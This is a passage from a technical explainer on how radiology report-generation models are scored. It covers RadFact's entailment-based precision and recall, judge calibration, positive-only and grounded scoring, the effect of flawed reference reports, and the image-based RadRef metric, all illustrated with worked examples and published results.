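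Detecting an error is also easier than naming its type. Huang and colleagues asked Jev to classify the discrepancies in 2,000 pairs of reports. For reports with a changed location, Jev attributed 34% of the discrepancy to a wrong location and 47% to a false finding.

### Calibrating the probabilities

A three-way probability gives more information than a yes or no, provided that the judge is *calibrated*. This means, for example, that about 20% of the sentences to which it gives a 20% chance of error do contain an error.

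Jev wasn't calibrated on ReXErr. Its average error probability was 33%, but 45% of the sentences had an error. Most of its probabilities were also extreme, with 93% below 10% or above 90%. Among the sentences with probabilities below 10%, the average was 0.4%, but 16.7% had an error. More than half of those missed errors were probably typos, repetitions and similar changes, which Jev wasn't expected to flag, so part of the poor calibration comes from what ReXErr counts as an error.

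To correct the probabilities, Huang and colleagues fitted an adjustment on half of the examinations and tested it on the other half. The average gap between predicted and actual error rates fell from 12.4 percentage points to 0.8. The same adjustment worked equally well for DeBERTa. It left the AUROC almost unchanged because it rescales the probabilities but mostly keeps their order. However, the adjustment fits a test in which nearly half of the sentences are wrong, so a better report generator would need a new one.

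Calibration matters most when the probabilities are added up to estimate the number of errors in a report. RadEvalX is a set of 100 generated reports in which two radiologists counted the errors. For the 10 reports with Jev's highest scores, the probabilities added up to an average of 8.5 errors, while the radiologists counted an average of 5.3.

### Running the judge again

A language model can give different verdicts on the same statement between runs. Part of this variation is deliberate. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 pairs of reports five times with several metrics. They ran RadFact with a newer open model, Qwen3.8-27B, instead of Llama 3. In the last column, 1 would mean that every run put the reports in the same order.

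| Metric | Temperature | Pairs with identical scores in all five runs | Agreement on order between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact | 0 | 88% | 0.928 |
| RadMatch | 0 | 82% | 0.965 |
| RadMatch | 1 | 10% | 0.662 |
| Jev | not applicable | 0% | 0.990 |

RadMatch runs at a temperature of 1 by default in this setup. At that temperature, two runs can rank the same reports noticeably differently, so a small difference between two report generators could be due to chance.

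Jev never gave a report the same score in all five runs, but it ranked the reports in almost the same order each time. Its probabilities shift slightly from run to run, so the total does too. RadFact gives all-or-nothing verdicts, and most of its scores didn't change. But because each report has only a few statements, one changed verdict can move a report past many others in the ranking.

The comparison somewhat favors Jev because Huang and colleagues split the reports once and reused the same statements for all of Jev's runs, but repeated RadFact's whole procedure, including the splitting, for each run. Some of RadFact's variation may therefore come from different statements rather than different verdicts.

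## Turning verdicts into precision and recall

RadFact turns the judge's verdicts into two fractions, one for each direction of the check:

logical precision = generated statements that the reference report entails / all generated statements

logical recall = reference statements that the generated report entails / all reference statements

In the example pair, the reference report entails two of the five generated statements, G2 (the heart is enlarged) and G4 (no pneumothorax), so logical precision is 2/5, or 0.4. The generated report entails only one of the four reference statements, R4 (no pneumothorax), so logical recall is 1/4, or 0.25. Their harmonic mean is the logical F1:

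F1 = 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 / (0.4 + 0.25) = 0.31

Earlier fact-checking metrics such as FActScore compare a text with one trusted source, such as Wikipedia. They measure only precision, because nobody expects the text to repeat everything in Wikipedia. A radiology report has to be complete as well as correct, so Bannur and colleagues check entailment in both directions. If the model had written only "No pneumothorax", its precision would be 1 even though it left out the effusion, the opacity and the enlarged heart, but its recall would be 1/4. F1 is a weaker safeguard against such omissions, because this one-line draft would get 0.4, more than the longer draft's 0.31.

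F1 also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. A draft with a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.4 would score 0.31 too, with more unsupported statements and fewer omissions. Microsoft describes RadFact as a suite of metrics, "not a single number", and the two fractions are more useful than F1 for finding out what a model gets wrong.

### What the failed statements contain

A precision of 0.4 means that 60% of the generated statements are unsupported. That sounds like a draft that is mostly made up, but the three failures have little in common:

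- G3, the nodule in the right upper lobe, is the error the metric exists to catch. If the patient has no nodule, this sentence could lead to an unnecessary CT scan.
- G1, small effusions on both sides, is right about the left side and unsupported on the right.
- G5, the intact bones, is a routine normal statement that the radiologist didn't write down. It is probably true and wouldn't change the patient's care.

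Each of the three lowers precision by 20 percentage points. A reasonable hallucination rate for this draft would be one statement in five if only the nodule counts, or two in five if the right-sided effusion counts too. Counting all three, for a rate of three in five, is hard to defend.

The recall of 0.25 is misleading in the same way, because it counts partly reported findings as if the draft had omitted them. Only R2, the left basilar opacity, is missing altogether. R1 fails only because the draft leaves out the slight increase, and R3 fails only because it leaves out the word "mildly".

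These near misses explain why the score depends so much on the earlier steps. Under Jev's criteria, which accept compatible descriptions, R1 and R3 pass, which raises recall to 3/4 and F1 to 0.52. If the splitter also divides G1 into a left and a right effusion, precision becomes 3/6 and F1 rises to 0.6, almost double its original value, although neither report has changed.

### Counting without matching

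Ordinary precision and recall share a numerator, the number of correct findings. RadFact's numerators can differ. In the example, they are 2 for precision and 1 for recall, because R3, the reference report's finding of a "mildly enlarged" heart, supports G2, but not the reverse.

The numerators can differ because RadFact doesn't pair each generated statement with one reference statement. As Bannur and colleagues point out, a statement can be evidence for several others or need several others as its evidence. If one report has "bilateral pleural effusions" and the other has a separate statement for each side, all three statements pass. Although the reports agree completely, strict pairing would leave one of the single-sided statements unmatched and count it as an error.

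The disadvantage is that repetition can raise precision. If the example draft contained "no pneumothorax" twice in different words and the splitter kept both sentences, precision would rise from 2/5 to 3/6.

A contradiction costs a point in both directions. Take a reference report with ten statements and a draft that agrees with all of them, then introduce one error:

| Change to the draft | Precision | Recall | F1 |
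|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves out one finding | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 |
| It adds one unsupported finding | 10/11 | 10/10 | 0.95 |
| It reverses one finding | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |

Reversing a finding, such as by writing "no pleural effusion" where the radiologist saw one, lowers F1 about twice as much as omitting it. This is somewhat reasonable, since the draft both asserts something false and fails to report something true. But a reader can't tell from precision and recall whether a model reversed one finding or omitted one and invented another, because both cases count as one error against each score.

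As Bannur and colleagues acknowledge, the metric can miss contradictions within a report because the judge considers one statement at a time. For example, a draft might state that there is a small left effusion and, two sentences later, that there is no effusion. If the reference report has a small left effusion, the first statement passes and the second fails, which lowers the draft's precision. Recall may not fall if the judge finds the first statement and accepts it as evidence. A radiologist would probably consider such a report unusable until someone had looked at the image again.

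### Averaging over a test set

There are two common ways to combine results across the hundreds or thousands of report pairs in a test set. One is to compute a score for each report and average the scores. The other is to pool the statements from all the reports and compute a single fraction.

Suppose the test set consists of the example draft, with 2 of 5 statements entailed, and a longer draft with 18 of 20. Averaging the precision of each report gives (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65, while pooling the statements gives 20/25 = 0.8. Pooled precision is the chance that a statement picked at random from all the drafts is entailed, so long reports dominate it. The average weights every report equally, so a statement in a short report counts for more than one in a long report.

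A single paper can use both conventions. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) computes one of its F1 scores by pooling all decisions about 18 findings across all scans. For another score, judged by a language model, it averages within each examination and then across examinations, counting missing answers as zero. Logical precision is defined as a fraction of sentences, which fits either convention, so a published RadFact score is hard to reproduce without the code or a description of the averaging.

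Researchers must also choose whether to average the F1 scores of individual reports or compute F1 from average precision and recall. The second method can hide poor individual reports. Suppose one draft has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the average F1 is 0.18. Average precision and average recall are both 0.55, however, so the F1 computed from them is also 0.55. Real drafts rarely have such a large gap between precision and recall.

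### Probabilities and counts

Huang and colleagues put Jev's three probabilities directly into the score: p_s for supported, p_c for contradicted and p_u for not addressed. The soft versions of precision and recall replace the number of passing statements with the sum of their support probabilities:

soft precision = sum of p_s over the generated statements / number of generated statements

soft recall = sum of p_s over the reference statements / number of reference statements

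Soft F1 is the harmonic mean of soft precision and soft recall. If the judge is undecided about a statement, that statement adds about half a point instead of zero or one, so a small change in the judge's confidence changes the score only slightly.

The main score in the study is a count of discrepancies:

discrepancy count = sum of (p_c + p_u) over the generated statements + sum of p_u over the reference statements

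Here are invented probabilities for the example pair, in line with the verdicts under Jev's criteria:

| Statement | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: small bilateral effusions | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| G2: heart enlarged | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| G3: nodule | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| G4: no pneumothorax | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| G5: bones intact | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
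| R1: small left effusion, increased | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| R2: left basilar opacity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| R3: heart mildly enlarged | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| R4: no pneumothorax | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Soft precision is 2.10/5 = 0.42, soft recall is 2.59/4 = 0.65, and soft F1 is 0.51. The generated side adds 2.90 to the discrepancy count and the reference side adds 1.05, for a total of 3.95. This is close to a hand count of four discrepancies: the right-sided effusion, the nodule, the bones and the missing opacity.

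The formula includes p_c for the generated statements but not for the reference statements, because a contradiction normally appears when either set is checked against the other report. If the draft says "no pleural effusion" and the radiologist reported one, each report contradicts the other's statement, so adding both would count one disagreement twice. An omission appears only when the reference statements are checked, so the sum over those statements has to include p_u. In the ten-statement example, omitting, adding or reversing a finding would each raise the count by one, but reversing a finding lowers F1 about twice as much as omitting or adding one.

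How the reports are split limits how well the correction works. The count goes up by three if a draft makes three separate statements about an effusion that the reference report rules out, but by one if the draft denies in a single sentence an effusion that the reference report describes in three statements.

Report length also affects counts and ratios differently. Adding ten correct statements to both reports in the example leaves the discrepancy count near 4 but raises precision under Jev's criteria from 2/5 to 12/15. A count is useful for estimating how many corrections a draft needs, and a ratio for judging how far to trust a sentence in it. Huang and colleagues also report a normalized count, which divides the total by the number of statements in both reports (3.95/9 = 0.44 here). They found that the choice between count and F1 can considerably change agreement with radiologists' error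 counts, depending on the dataset.

Two further variants change the weights. One halves or doubles the penalty for statements that the other report doesn't address, so G5 and R2 would count less or more than a contradiction. The other multiplies each discrepancy by Jev's estimate of how much the finding matters clinically. In all versions, a report with no statements would cause a division by zero, so the software sets its precision or recall to zero.

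### Scoring only the positive findings

G4 and R4 state only that there is no pneumothorax, but they account for half of the example's precision and all of its recall. In longer reports, such normal statements can determine most of the score. Chest CT is an extreme case because radiologists often describe every organ in the scan, even the normal ones.

*Comprehensive language–image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (Wald, Hamamci and colleagues, 2025) adapted RadFact to CT in two versions, with GPT-4o as the judge. RadFact-CT (+/-) scores all statements, while RadFact-CT (+) scores only positive findings and excludes statements that something is absent, normal or unremarkable.

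If we count only positive findings, the example draft has three statements, G1, G2 and G3. Only the enlarged heart passes, so precision is 1/3. The reference report has R1, R2 and R3, and none of them pass, so recall is 0/3 and F1 drops from 0.31 to 0. The harmless G5 no longer lowers precision, but the draft also gets no credit in either score for correctly stating "no pneumothorax".

Wald and colleagues compared nine image encoders. They attached the same small language model to each and trained it to write the findings section for scans from CT-RATE. The table shows six of the nine. The two whose names start with COLIPRI are the team's own.

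| Image encoder | F1, all statements | F1, positives | Precision, positives | Recall, positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 68.7 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| Merlin | 68.2 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| CT-FM | 67.4 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| COLIPRI-CM | 67.0 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| COLIPRI-CRM | 66.9 | 22.4 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Curia | 66.3 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 11.6 |

On all statements, the nine encoders score within 2.4 points of each other, and CT-CLIP comes first. On positive statements alone, COLIPRI-CM scores almost twice as high as CT-CLIP, and their confidence intervals are far apart. Although F1 on all statements is near 67, even the best model gets only about a quarter of its positive statements right and reports about a fifth of the radiologist's.

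For example, a draft might contain 16 normal statements, 13 of them supported, and 4 abnormal ones, 1 of them supported. Its overall precision is 14/20, or 70%. If a better model gets a second abnormal finding right, overall precision rises only to 75%, while precision on the abnormal statements doubles from 25% to 50%. Three more mistakes in the normal statements would more than cancel the gain in overall precision. Wald and colleagues conclude that correct normal statements can mask low sensitivity to disease.

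*RadAgent* (2026) describes the opposite distortion in GREEN, a metric in which a language model counts matching findings and errors. When the reference report lists many normal findings and the draft concentrates on abnormal ones, the draft's score can fall drastically. Logical recall over all statements has the same weakness.

Positive-only scoring also fails to distinguish false denials from omissions. If the draft denies a finding that the radiologist reported, the denial is a negative statement, so it is excluded from precision and lowers only recall, as an omission would. But a denial gives the doctor reading the draft a wrong answer, while an omission leaves the question open. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (2026) therefore counts false negations separately. On 1,505 chest CTs, the report generators DiffVP and ConDiff had almost the same recall for lung nodules, 67.2% and 66.1%,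 but DiffVP wrongly denied nodules in 0.5 of every 100 reports and ConDiff in 3.1. For enlarged lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, ConDiff did better than the earlier systems on both measures, with a recall of 48.2% against at most 15.0%, and 5.6 false negations per 100 reports against 12.2 or more.

The method also needs a person or model to decide which statements are positive. When Wald and colleagues had a language model pick out the positive findings in reports for training, all 50 of the extracted sentences they checked by hand had a basis in the original reports. But in one report the model missed calcified plaque in the wall of the aorta, and it didn't count "Heart size increased" as positive, a case they consider ambiguous. If the heart finding in the example weren't counted as positive either, precision on positives would fall from 1/3 to 0/2.

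Precision and recall are also undefined for a normal examination when the draft is correct, because neither the draft nor its reference report contains any positive statements. If the software sets undefined values to zero and averages per report, a perfect draft gets the worst possible score. Pooling statements across reports avoids this penalty, but the correct draft then has no effect on the model's score.

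Yang and colleagues choose a compromise for RadSEM. They compute one F1 for abnormal and one for normal statements, then weight them 0.9 and 0.1. RadSEM does pair statements one to one, so each F1 is twice the number of matched pairs divided by that same figure plus the unmatched statements on both sides. In one of their cases, the reference report describes a mild curvature of the spine and a prominent aortic knob (the bulge of the aorta on a chest X-ray), and the draft denies both. The other 4 abnormal and 15 normal findings match:

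abnormal F1 = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.800

normal F1 = 30 / (30 + 2) = 0.938

RadSEM = 0.9 × 0.800 + 0.1 × 0.938 = 0.814

If every statement had equal weight, the same draft would have scored 38/42, or 0.90. With unequal weights, the two wrong denials still count both as missed abnormal findings and as unsupported normal ones, but nearly all of the penalty comes from the missed findings. RadMatch, the metric by Corbière and colleagues, does not penalize an extra normal statement such as G5.

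### Checking where the finding is marked

When a model such as MAIRA-2 also marks its findings with boxes on the image, the report is called *grounded*. Statements such as "no pneumothorax" or "the lungs are clear" don't need a box, and neither do abnormalities without a specific location, such as a diffuse opacity. A statement can have several boxes, for example one for each side of a bilateral effusion.

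RadFact compares the boxes of each accepted statement with those of the sentences that the judge listed as evidence. The statement is *spatially entailed* if at least half of the pixels in its boxes lie inside the combined evidence boxes. Bannur and colleagues reason that a larger box is a stronger claim than a smaller one inside it, because it marks more of the image as abnormal. A box can therefore pass easily if it is too small, but it fails if it is too large.

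Four scores follow from this, two for each direction:

- **Grounding precision** and **grounding recall** consider only statements that have boxes and that the other report entails. They give the fraction of these that are also spatially entailed.
- **Spatial precision** and **spatial recall** consider all statements with boxes. They give the fraction that pass both the text check and the box check.

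Suppose a draft marks a left basilar opacity with a box of 50 by 40 pixels (2,000 pixels) and also marks a nodule that the reference report doesn't mention. The radiologist marked the same opacity with a box of 40 by 20 pixels (800 pixels), which lies entirely inside the model's box, and also marked an effusion that the draft leaves out.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding precision | only 800 of the opacity's 2,000 pixels (40%) lie in the radiologist's box | 0/1 |
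| Grounding recall | all 800 of the radiologist's pixels lie in the model's box | 1/1 |
| Spatial precision | the opacity fails on its box and the nodule on its text | 0/2 |
| Spatial recall | the opacity passes and the effusion fails on its text | 1/2 |

If the model's box had been 40 by 30 pixels around the same area, two thirds of it would have been inside the radiologist's box. Grounding precision would then be 1/1 and spatial precision 1/2.

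Spatial scores are necessary because grounding scores exclude boxes attached to wrong statements. A model could mark ten invented nodules and still have perfect grounding precision if it placed the box for its one correct finding well. Microsoft includes the spatial scores for this reason, but concedes they are harder to interpret.

Bannur and colleagues tested MAIRA-2 on two sets of grounded reports. GR-Bench has 1,231 test examples from a private collection of US hospital data, and PadChest-GR has 915 from PadChest.

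| Score | GR-Bench | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding precision | 68.8 | 80.2 |
| Grounding recall | 90.6 | 76.6 |
| Spatial precision | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| Spatial recall | 34.2 | 23.8 |

Boxes that are too large, as in the small example, would explain the gap between grounding precision and recall on GR-Bench, and a separate test supports this. When Bannur and colleagues gave the model the report up to a statement and had it draw only the boxes, its boxes covered 84.1% of the area the annotators had marked, but only 68.7% of the area it drew was inside the marked area. On PadChest-GR the two figures were nearly equal, at 66.9% and 63.5%, and so were grounding precision and recall.

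The low spatial scores are due more to the text than to the boxes. If the statements are pooled, spatial precision equals grounding precision multiplied by the share of boxed statements that pass the text check. On GR-Bench, that share is about 49% for precision (33.5 divided by 68.8) and, by the same calculation, about 38% for recall. MAIRA-2's logical precision and recall on GR-Bench, which cover all statements with or without boxes, were both above 70%. Normal findings have no boxes, so the boxed statements are almost all positive, and the gap between boxed statements and all statements resembles the one between the two CT versions of RadFact.

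The box check has weaknesses too. It adds up the pixels of all of a statement's boxes, so a statement about a bilateral effusion can pass with one box in entirely the wrong place if the other is larger and correct. It also depends on the evidence the judge lists, so if the judge reaches the right verdict but lists the wrong sentence, the software compares the box with the wrong part of the image.

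*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) uses RadFact's scheme but combines each precision and recall pair into an F1 score. In the small example, grounding F1 would be 0 because precision is 0, even though the model's box contains the whole opacity.

*Scalable Training of Spatially Grounded 2D Vision-Language Models for Radiology* (2026) proposes Grounding-IoU, a score with no pass mark. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score multiplies each overlap by the similarity of the two descriptions, adds up the results and divides by the number of findings in whichever report has more. For the opacity, the overlap is 800/2,000, or 0.4. If the wording matches perfectly and each report has two findings, the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The oversized box gets partial credit, but the score is a single number that would be the same if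 the nodule had been omitted and the effusion invented.

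## When the reference report is silent, incomplete or wrong

A statement that the reference report doesn't support can still be true, because the radiologist may have overlooked the finding, considered it too minor to mention, or made a mistake. A false statement can also pass the entailment check if the radiologist made the same error.

### Where the scores and the truth come apart

The table shows how gaps and errors in the reference report affect logical precision and recall.

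| What happened | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The draft contains a real finding that the radiologist left out | falls | no effect |
| The draft contains a correct normal statement that the radiologist didn't write down | falls | no effect |
| The draft repeats a mistake in the reference report | rises | rises |
| The draft is right where the reference report is mistaken | falls | falls |
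| Both reports miss a finding | no effect | no effect |

RadFact cannot distinguish invented findings from real ones that the reference report omits. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, show a chest X-ray with a dialysis catheter on the right side, which their report generator mentioned but the radiologist's report omitted. In one of the MAIRA-2 drafts that Bannur and colleagues discuss, the model reported a breastbone deformity that is clear only on the side view and is missing from the reference report.

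Reference reports also contain errors. In another MAIRA-2 example, the reference report describes a slight compression fracture of "t1", a vertebra at the top of the chest. Radiologists who looked at the image placed the fracture at L1, in the lower back, and suspected a typing error. MAIRA-2 missed the fracture, but a draft that correctly placed it at L1 would have lost a point in both directions, because neither report's description of the fracture would entail the other's.

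The same radiologists were concerned that small fractures often go unreported and so might be missing from the training data. A model trained on such reports will tend to omit the same findings that radiologists do, and its recall will stay high. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, point out that comparing two texts gives no evidence of a finding absent from both.

### How often radiologists' reports are wrong

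The Seoul study by Lim and colleagues also gives an error rate for ordinary reports, because the three chest radiologists rated the original reports blind, mixed in with the generated ones. They used RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale. In 13.9% of the 1,434 ratings, they found a clinically significant miss that they considered unacceptable. Including clinically significant misses that they considered understandable, the figure was 30.3%. They would have accepted 43.5% of the reports without change.

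These rates are probably higher than in many hospitals. Residents wrote most of the earlier reports, and during a national strike of junior doctors the remaining radiologists covered the emergency department on top of their usual work. The reports were also very short. Still, the best of the five models, AIRead, had unacceptable significant misses in only 5.3% of ratings. If the radiologists' reports had served as its reference, some of the findings counted as unsupported would have corrected errors in those reports.

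Error rates like these depend heavily on who does the checking. Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists count false findings and omissions in 200 reports, half written by radiologists and half by models. The intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.21, so only about a fifth of the variation in the counts came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from the readers and chance. Averaging the two readers' counts raised the correlation to 0.35.

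### What silence means

Metrics differ in how they treat a finding that the reference report doesn't mention. RadFact counts every such statement as an error. Corbière and colleagues designed RadMatch to treat unmentioned findings as absent, so an unsupported statement counts as an error only if it asserts an abnormality. They chose this rule because the inclusion of routine normal statements varies with house style. They describe a third convention in CRIMSON, which uses a language model to extract and compare only the abnormal findings.

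The table applies the three conventions to "the bones are intact".

| Situation | RadFact | RadMatch | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the draft has the statement | unsupported, so precision falls | no error | not scored |
| Only the reference report has it | omission, so recall falls | no error if routine, an error if it answers the clinical question | not scored |
| The draft has it, but the reference report describes a rib fracture | precision and recall both fall | one error, for the contradicted fracture | presumably a missed fracture |

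In the example pair, this choice changes precision from 2/5 to 2/4. It matters more when reference reports are short. Bannur and colleagues suggest that short reports are one reason MAIRA-2's logical precision was only 56% on PadChest-GR, compared with more than 70% on GR-Bench.

RadMatch's convention is reasonable for obvious abnormalities, since a radiologist who saw a large effusion would normally report it. It is weaker for subtle ones, which the radiologist may miss. In the Seoul data, CT showed a pleural effusion in 30% of the patients whose original report did not assert one.

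Ignoring extra normal statements also creates a problem, because a model could write "the bones are intact" for every patient and be penalized only when the reference report mentioned a bone abnormality. If the radiologist overlooked a fracture, the false reassurance would go unpenalized. RadFact would penalize it, but only because it penalizes the same sentence in patients whose bones are intact.

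Even a reference report that mentions the bones may not establish whether a draft describes them wrongly. In the draft with the breastbone deformity, MAIRA-2 also called the bones intact, while the reference report described them as demineralized. Two consultant radiologists said that the demineralization was hard to see on the images and considered it a borderline finding.

### Correcting precision for true statements

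Let P be the logical precision and u the share of unsupported statements that are true. If all the supported statements are true as well, then

share of true statements = P + u(1 − P)

In the example pair, P is 0.4. If the patient has intact bones but no nodule and no effusion on the right, one of the three unsupported statements is true, and the share of true statements is 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6.

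MAIRA-2 had a logical precision of 52.9% on the MIMIC-CXR test set. Depending on u, that figure is compatible with very different models:

| Share of unsupported statements that are true (u) | Share of all statements that are true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.75 | 88% |

The formula gives slightly high figures because it ignores errors in the reference reports. If a share e of the supported statements is false, the first term becomes P(1 − e). With u at 0.5 and e at 0.05, MAIRA-2's figure would fall from 76% to 74%.

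Since u can differ between models, the correction can also reverse a ranking. If a terse model has a precision of 0.6 and a u of 0.2, 68% of its statements are true. A wordier model that makes many correct but unsupported normal statements might have a precision of 0.5 and a u of 0.6, which gives 80%. MedGemma may be an extreme case. Most of the text in its 275-word reports would be unsupported by five-word reference reports. Yet the raters in Seoul found clinically significant misses in 27.9% of its reports, about the same rate as for the radiologists.

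Measuring u directly requires a radiologist to read the image. It takes less work to calculate how large u would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Corbière and colleagues did this after finding that most CT models left more significant errors than a normal template, a fixed report that states only normal findings whatever the image shows. On two of their datasets, even the most favorable model would have matched the template only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported claims were not errors.

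Other parts of the reference report can sometimes show that an unsupported claim is false. Corbière and colleagues found that Merlin, a CT model, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 86% of the examinations in one dataset whose reference report describes a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis in 57% of the examinations whose reference report mentions atelectasis and in 49% of the others. Radiologists are unlikely to have left atelectasis out of the reports for half of those other patients, so the model probably reported it largely regardless of what the scan showed. For NV-Reason-CT, the two rates were 47% and 11%, so a larger share of its unsupported atelectasis claims could be true.

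### A radiologist's review of 20 drafts

Bannur and colleagues had a chest radiologist review 20 randomly chosen MAIRA-2 drafts from GR-Bench. The radiologist could accept, edit or delete each sentence and add missing ones. They accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) unchanged. Logical precision on the full GR-Bench test set was much lower, at more than 70% for the final model and 73.5% for a slightly earlier version. Putting 0.91 and 0.735 into the formula gives a u of about two thirds, which would mean that most of the unsupported statements were true.

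That would be a weak estimate. One figure comes from a single radiologist and 20 drafts, the other from 1,231 test examples. They also measure different things, because the radiologist judged whether a sentence was acceptable in a draft, which is a looser standard than entailment. In the example with the breastbone deformity, MAIRA-2 described the aorta as "compatible with hypertension". This wasn't in the reference report, but the consultants found it acceptable because the aorta was slightly tortuous. Someone correcting a finished draft may also leave borderline sentences unchanged. Part of the gap comes from this leniency, and the rest may come from true findings that the reference reports left out.

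The review also differs from the metric on what MAIRA-2 gets wrong. The earlier version's logical precision and recall were nearly equal, at 73.5% and 72.4%, but 15 of the radiologist's 25 corrections were for omissions. Only two of the errors, both omissions, had significant clinical implications. The radiologist compared the drafts to the work of a junior to mid-level resident and said they still needed expert review.

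### Invented comparisons with earlier examinations

A model that received no earlier examination has no basis for a comparison such as "the effusion is unchanged", even if it turns out to be true.

Bannur and colleagues tested this on 2,181 MIMIC-CXR examinations that had an earlier study. They withheld the earlier image, the earlier report and the comparison section of the new report, either during testing only or during both training and testing. They used Llama 3 to detect which generated reports mentioned a comparison. It was right 98% of the time in a check on 100 MIMIC-CXR samples.

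| Access to earlier study and comparison section | Reports that mention a comparison | Logical precision |
|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| In training only | 38.6% | 45.5% |
| Never | 75.8% | 50.6% |

When a model isn't given the earlier study or the comparison section, almost none of its reports should contain a comparison. The model that never had these inputs still made comparisons in three quarters of its reports. The model that had them in training but not in testing made about half as many, apparently because it had learned that comparisons depend on them. In a similar test, a model that never had the side view or the technique section mentioned a side view in 36.1% of its reports, compared with 5.1% for a model that had lost them only for testing.

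Logical precision does not reflect the difference. The model that made comparisons in 75.8% of its reports scored five points higher than the one that made them in 38.6%. This is partly because withholding an input a model has learned to rely on also worsens its other findings. But about 92% of the radiologists' reports in this test mention a comparison, so the reference report will often support a guess such as "unchanged". The metric then counts the guess as correct, although the model had nothing to compare.

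Invented comparisons with earlier examinations remain common in newer systems. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested report generators on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. An exploratory review found unsupported comparisons in 8 of the 22 cases. In a separate review of the same examinations, two physicians found them in 20 reports from a baseline model and in 9 from the new model, which weighs retrieved reports against the image. The two reviews used different procedures and error definitions, and Fan and colleagues couldn't fully verify the blinding. The drop from 20 to 9 is large even for a small sample, but 20 of the new model's 22 reports still contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement.

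### Scoring a report against the image

If the reference report is the problem, one solution is to do without it. RadRef, which Schwartz and colleagues published in November 2026, needs only the chest X-ray, the generated report and the indication. It works as follows:

1. For each of 69 findings, the image model MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions: whether the finding is present, and whether the chest is free of it. RadRef averages the probability of "yes" to the presence question and "no" to the absence question. The result is a *belief* between 0 and 1. If the model simply tends to agree and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both times, the belief is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which means no opinion.
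2. A separate model, RadVLM-7B, describes the image five times without being asked about any particular finding. If four of the five descriptions mention a finding, its belief is raised to at least 0.8.
3. A language model marks each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned in the generated report. Hedged findings count as asserted, and "the lungs are clear" counts as a denial of everything it rules out.
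4. An asserted finding scores the belief minus 3/4, a denied finding scores 1/4 minus the belief, and an unmentioned finding scores 0.
5. RadRef gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the indication and on which the image model is confident. It adds up the weighted scores and divides by the best total that the beliefs would allow, calculated without one of the adjustments for uncertainty.

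The thresholds come from the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. RadRef treats an assertion as a forecast of 1, a denial as 0 and silence as 1/2. If the belief that the finding is present is I, the expected squared error is 1 − I for an assertion and 1/4 for silence. Asserting the finding therefore lowers the expected squared error by 1/4 − (1 − I), or I − 3/4, compared with silence.

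In one example, Schwartz and colleagues score a radiologist's report and a MAIRA-2 draft for the same X-ray. The table shows three of the findings, with the scores before weighting. The mediastinum is the space between the lungs.

| Finding | Belief | Radiologist's report | MAIRA-2 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.80 | asserted, +0.05 | not mentioned, 0 |
| Widened mediastinum | 0.36 | not mentioned, 0 | asserted, −0.39 |
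| Pneumothorax | 0.02 | denied, +0.23 | denied, +0.23 |

Over all findings, the weighted scores were +0.20 for the radiologist and +0.04 for MAIRA-2. Omitting a finding carries no separate penalty, but the draft doesn't get the credit it could have earned. A finding that both reports miss can therefore still affect the RadRef score. "The bones are intact" would presumably count as denying a fracture and earn credit if the image model gave a fracture a low probability, regardless of what the radiologist wrote.

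A separate score, RadRef-FF, measures only false findings. It is the number of asserted findings with a belief below 1/4, negated so that higher is better. The widened mediastinum does not count, because its belief is 0.36. When Schwartz and colleagues used RadRef-FF to rank two reports on the same image, the rank correlation with radiologists' counts of false findings was 0.29 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement). Counting each report's assertions instead gave 0.15.

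### When the image model is wrong

RadRef replaces errors in the reference report with errors by the image model. Schwartz and colleagues counted MedGemma-27B as confident when its belief was at most 0.25 or at least 0.75, which was the case for 55% of the findings they checked. Its confident false-negative rate was 17.5%, and its confident false-positive rate was 12.5%. The correct answers came from radiologists' reports, so some of these errors may be the radiologists' rather than the model's.

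A weaker image model can make the score favor reports with more errors. Schwartz and colleagues looked at findings that a report asserted but the reference report denied. The average belief in these findings was 0.30 with MedGemma-27B and 0.75 with the smaller MedGemma-4B, so the score would barely penalize them with the smaller model. With that model, RadRef tended slightly to rank reports with more errors higher.

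Even with the larger model, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, meaning that the image model's output contradicted them more than it supported them. Nobody independently checked whether the report or the image model was correct in these cases. However, switching to another image model changed the share of negative scores by 15.4 percentage points, while switching report parsers changed it by at most 1.8. The image model may also miss what the radiologists tend to miss if it was trained on their reports.

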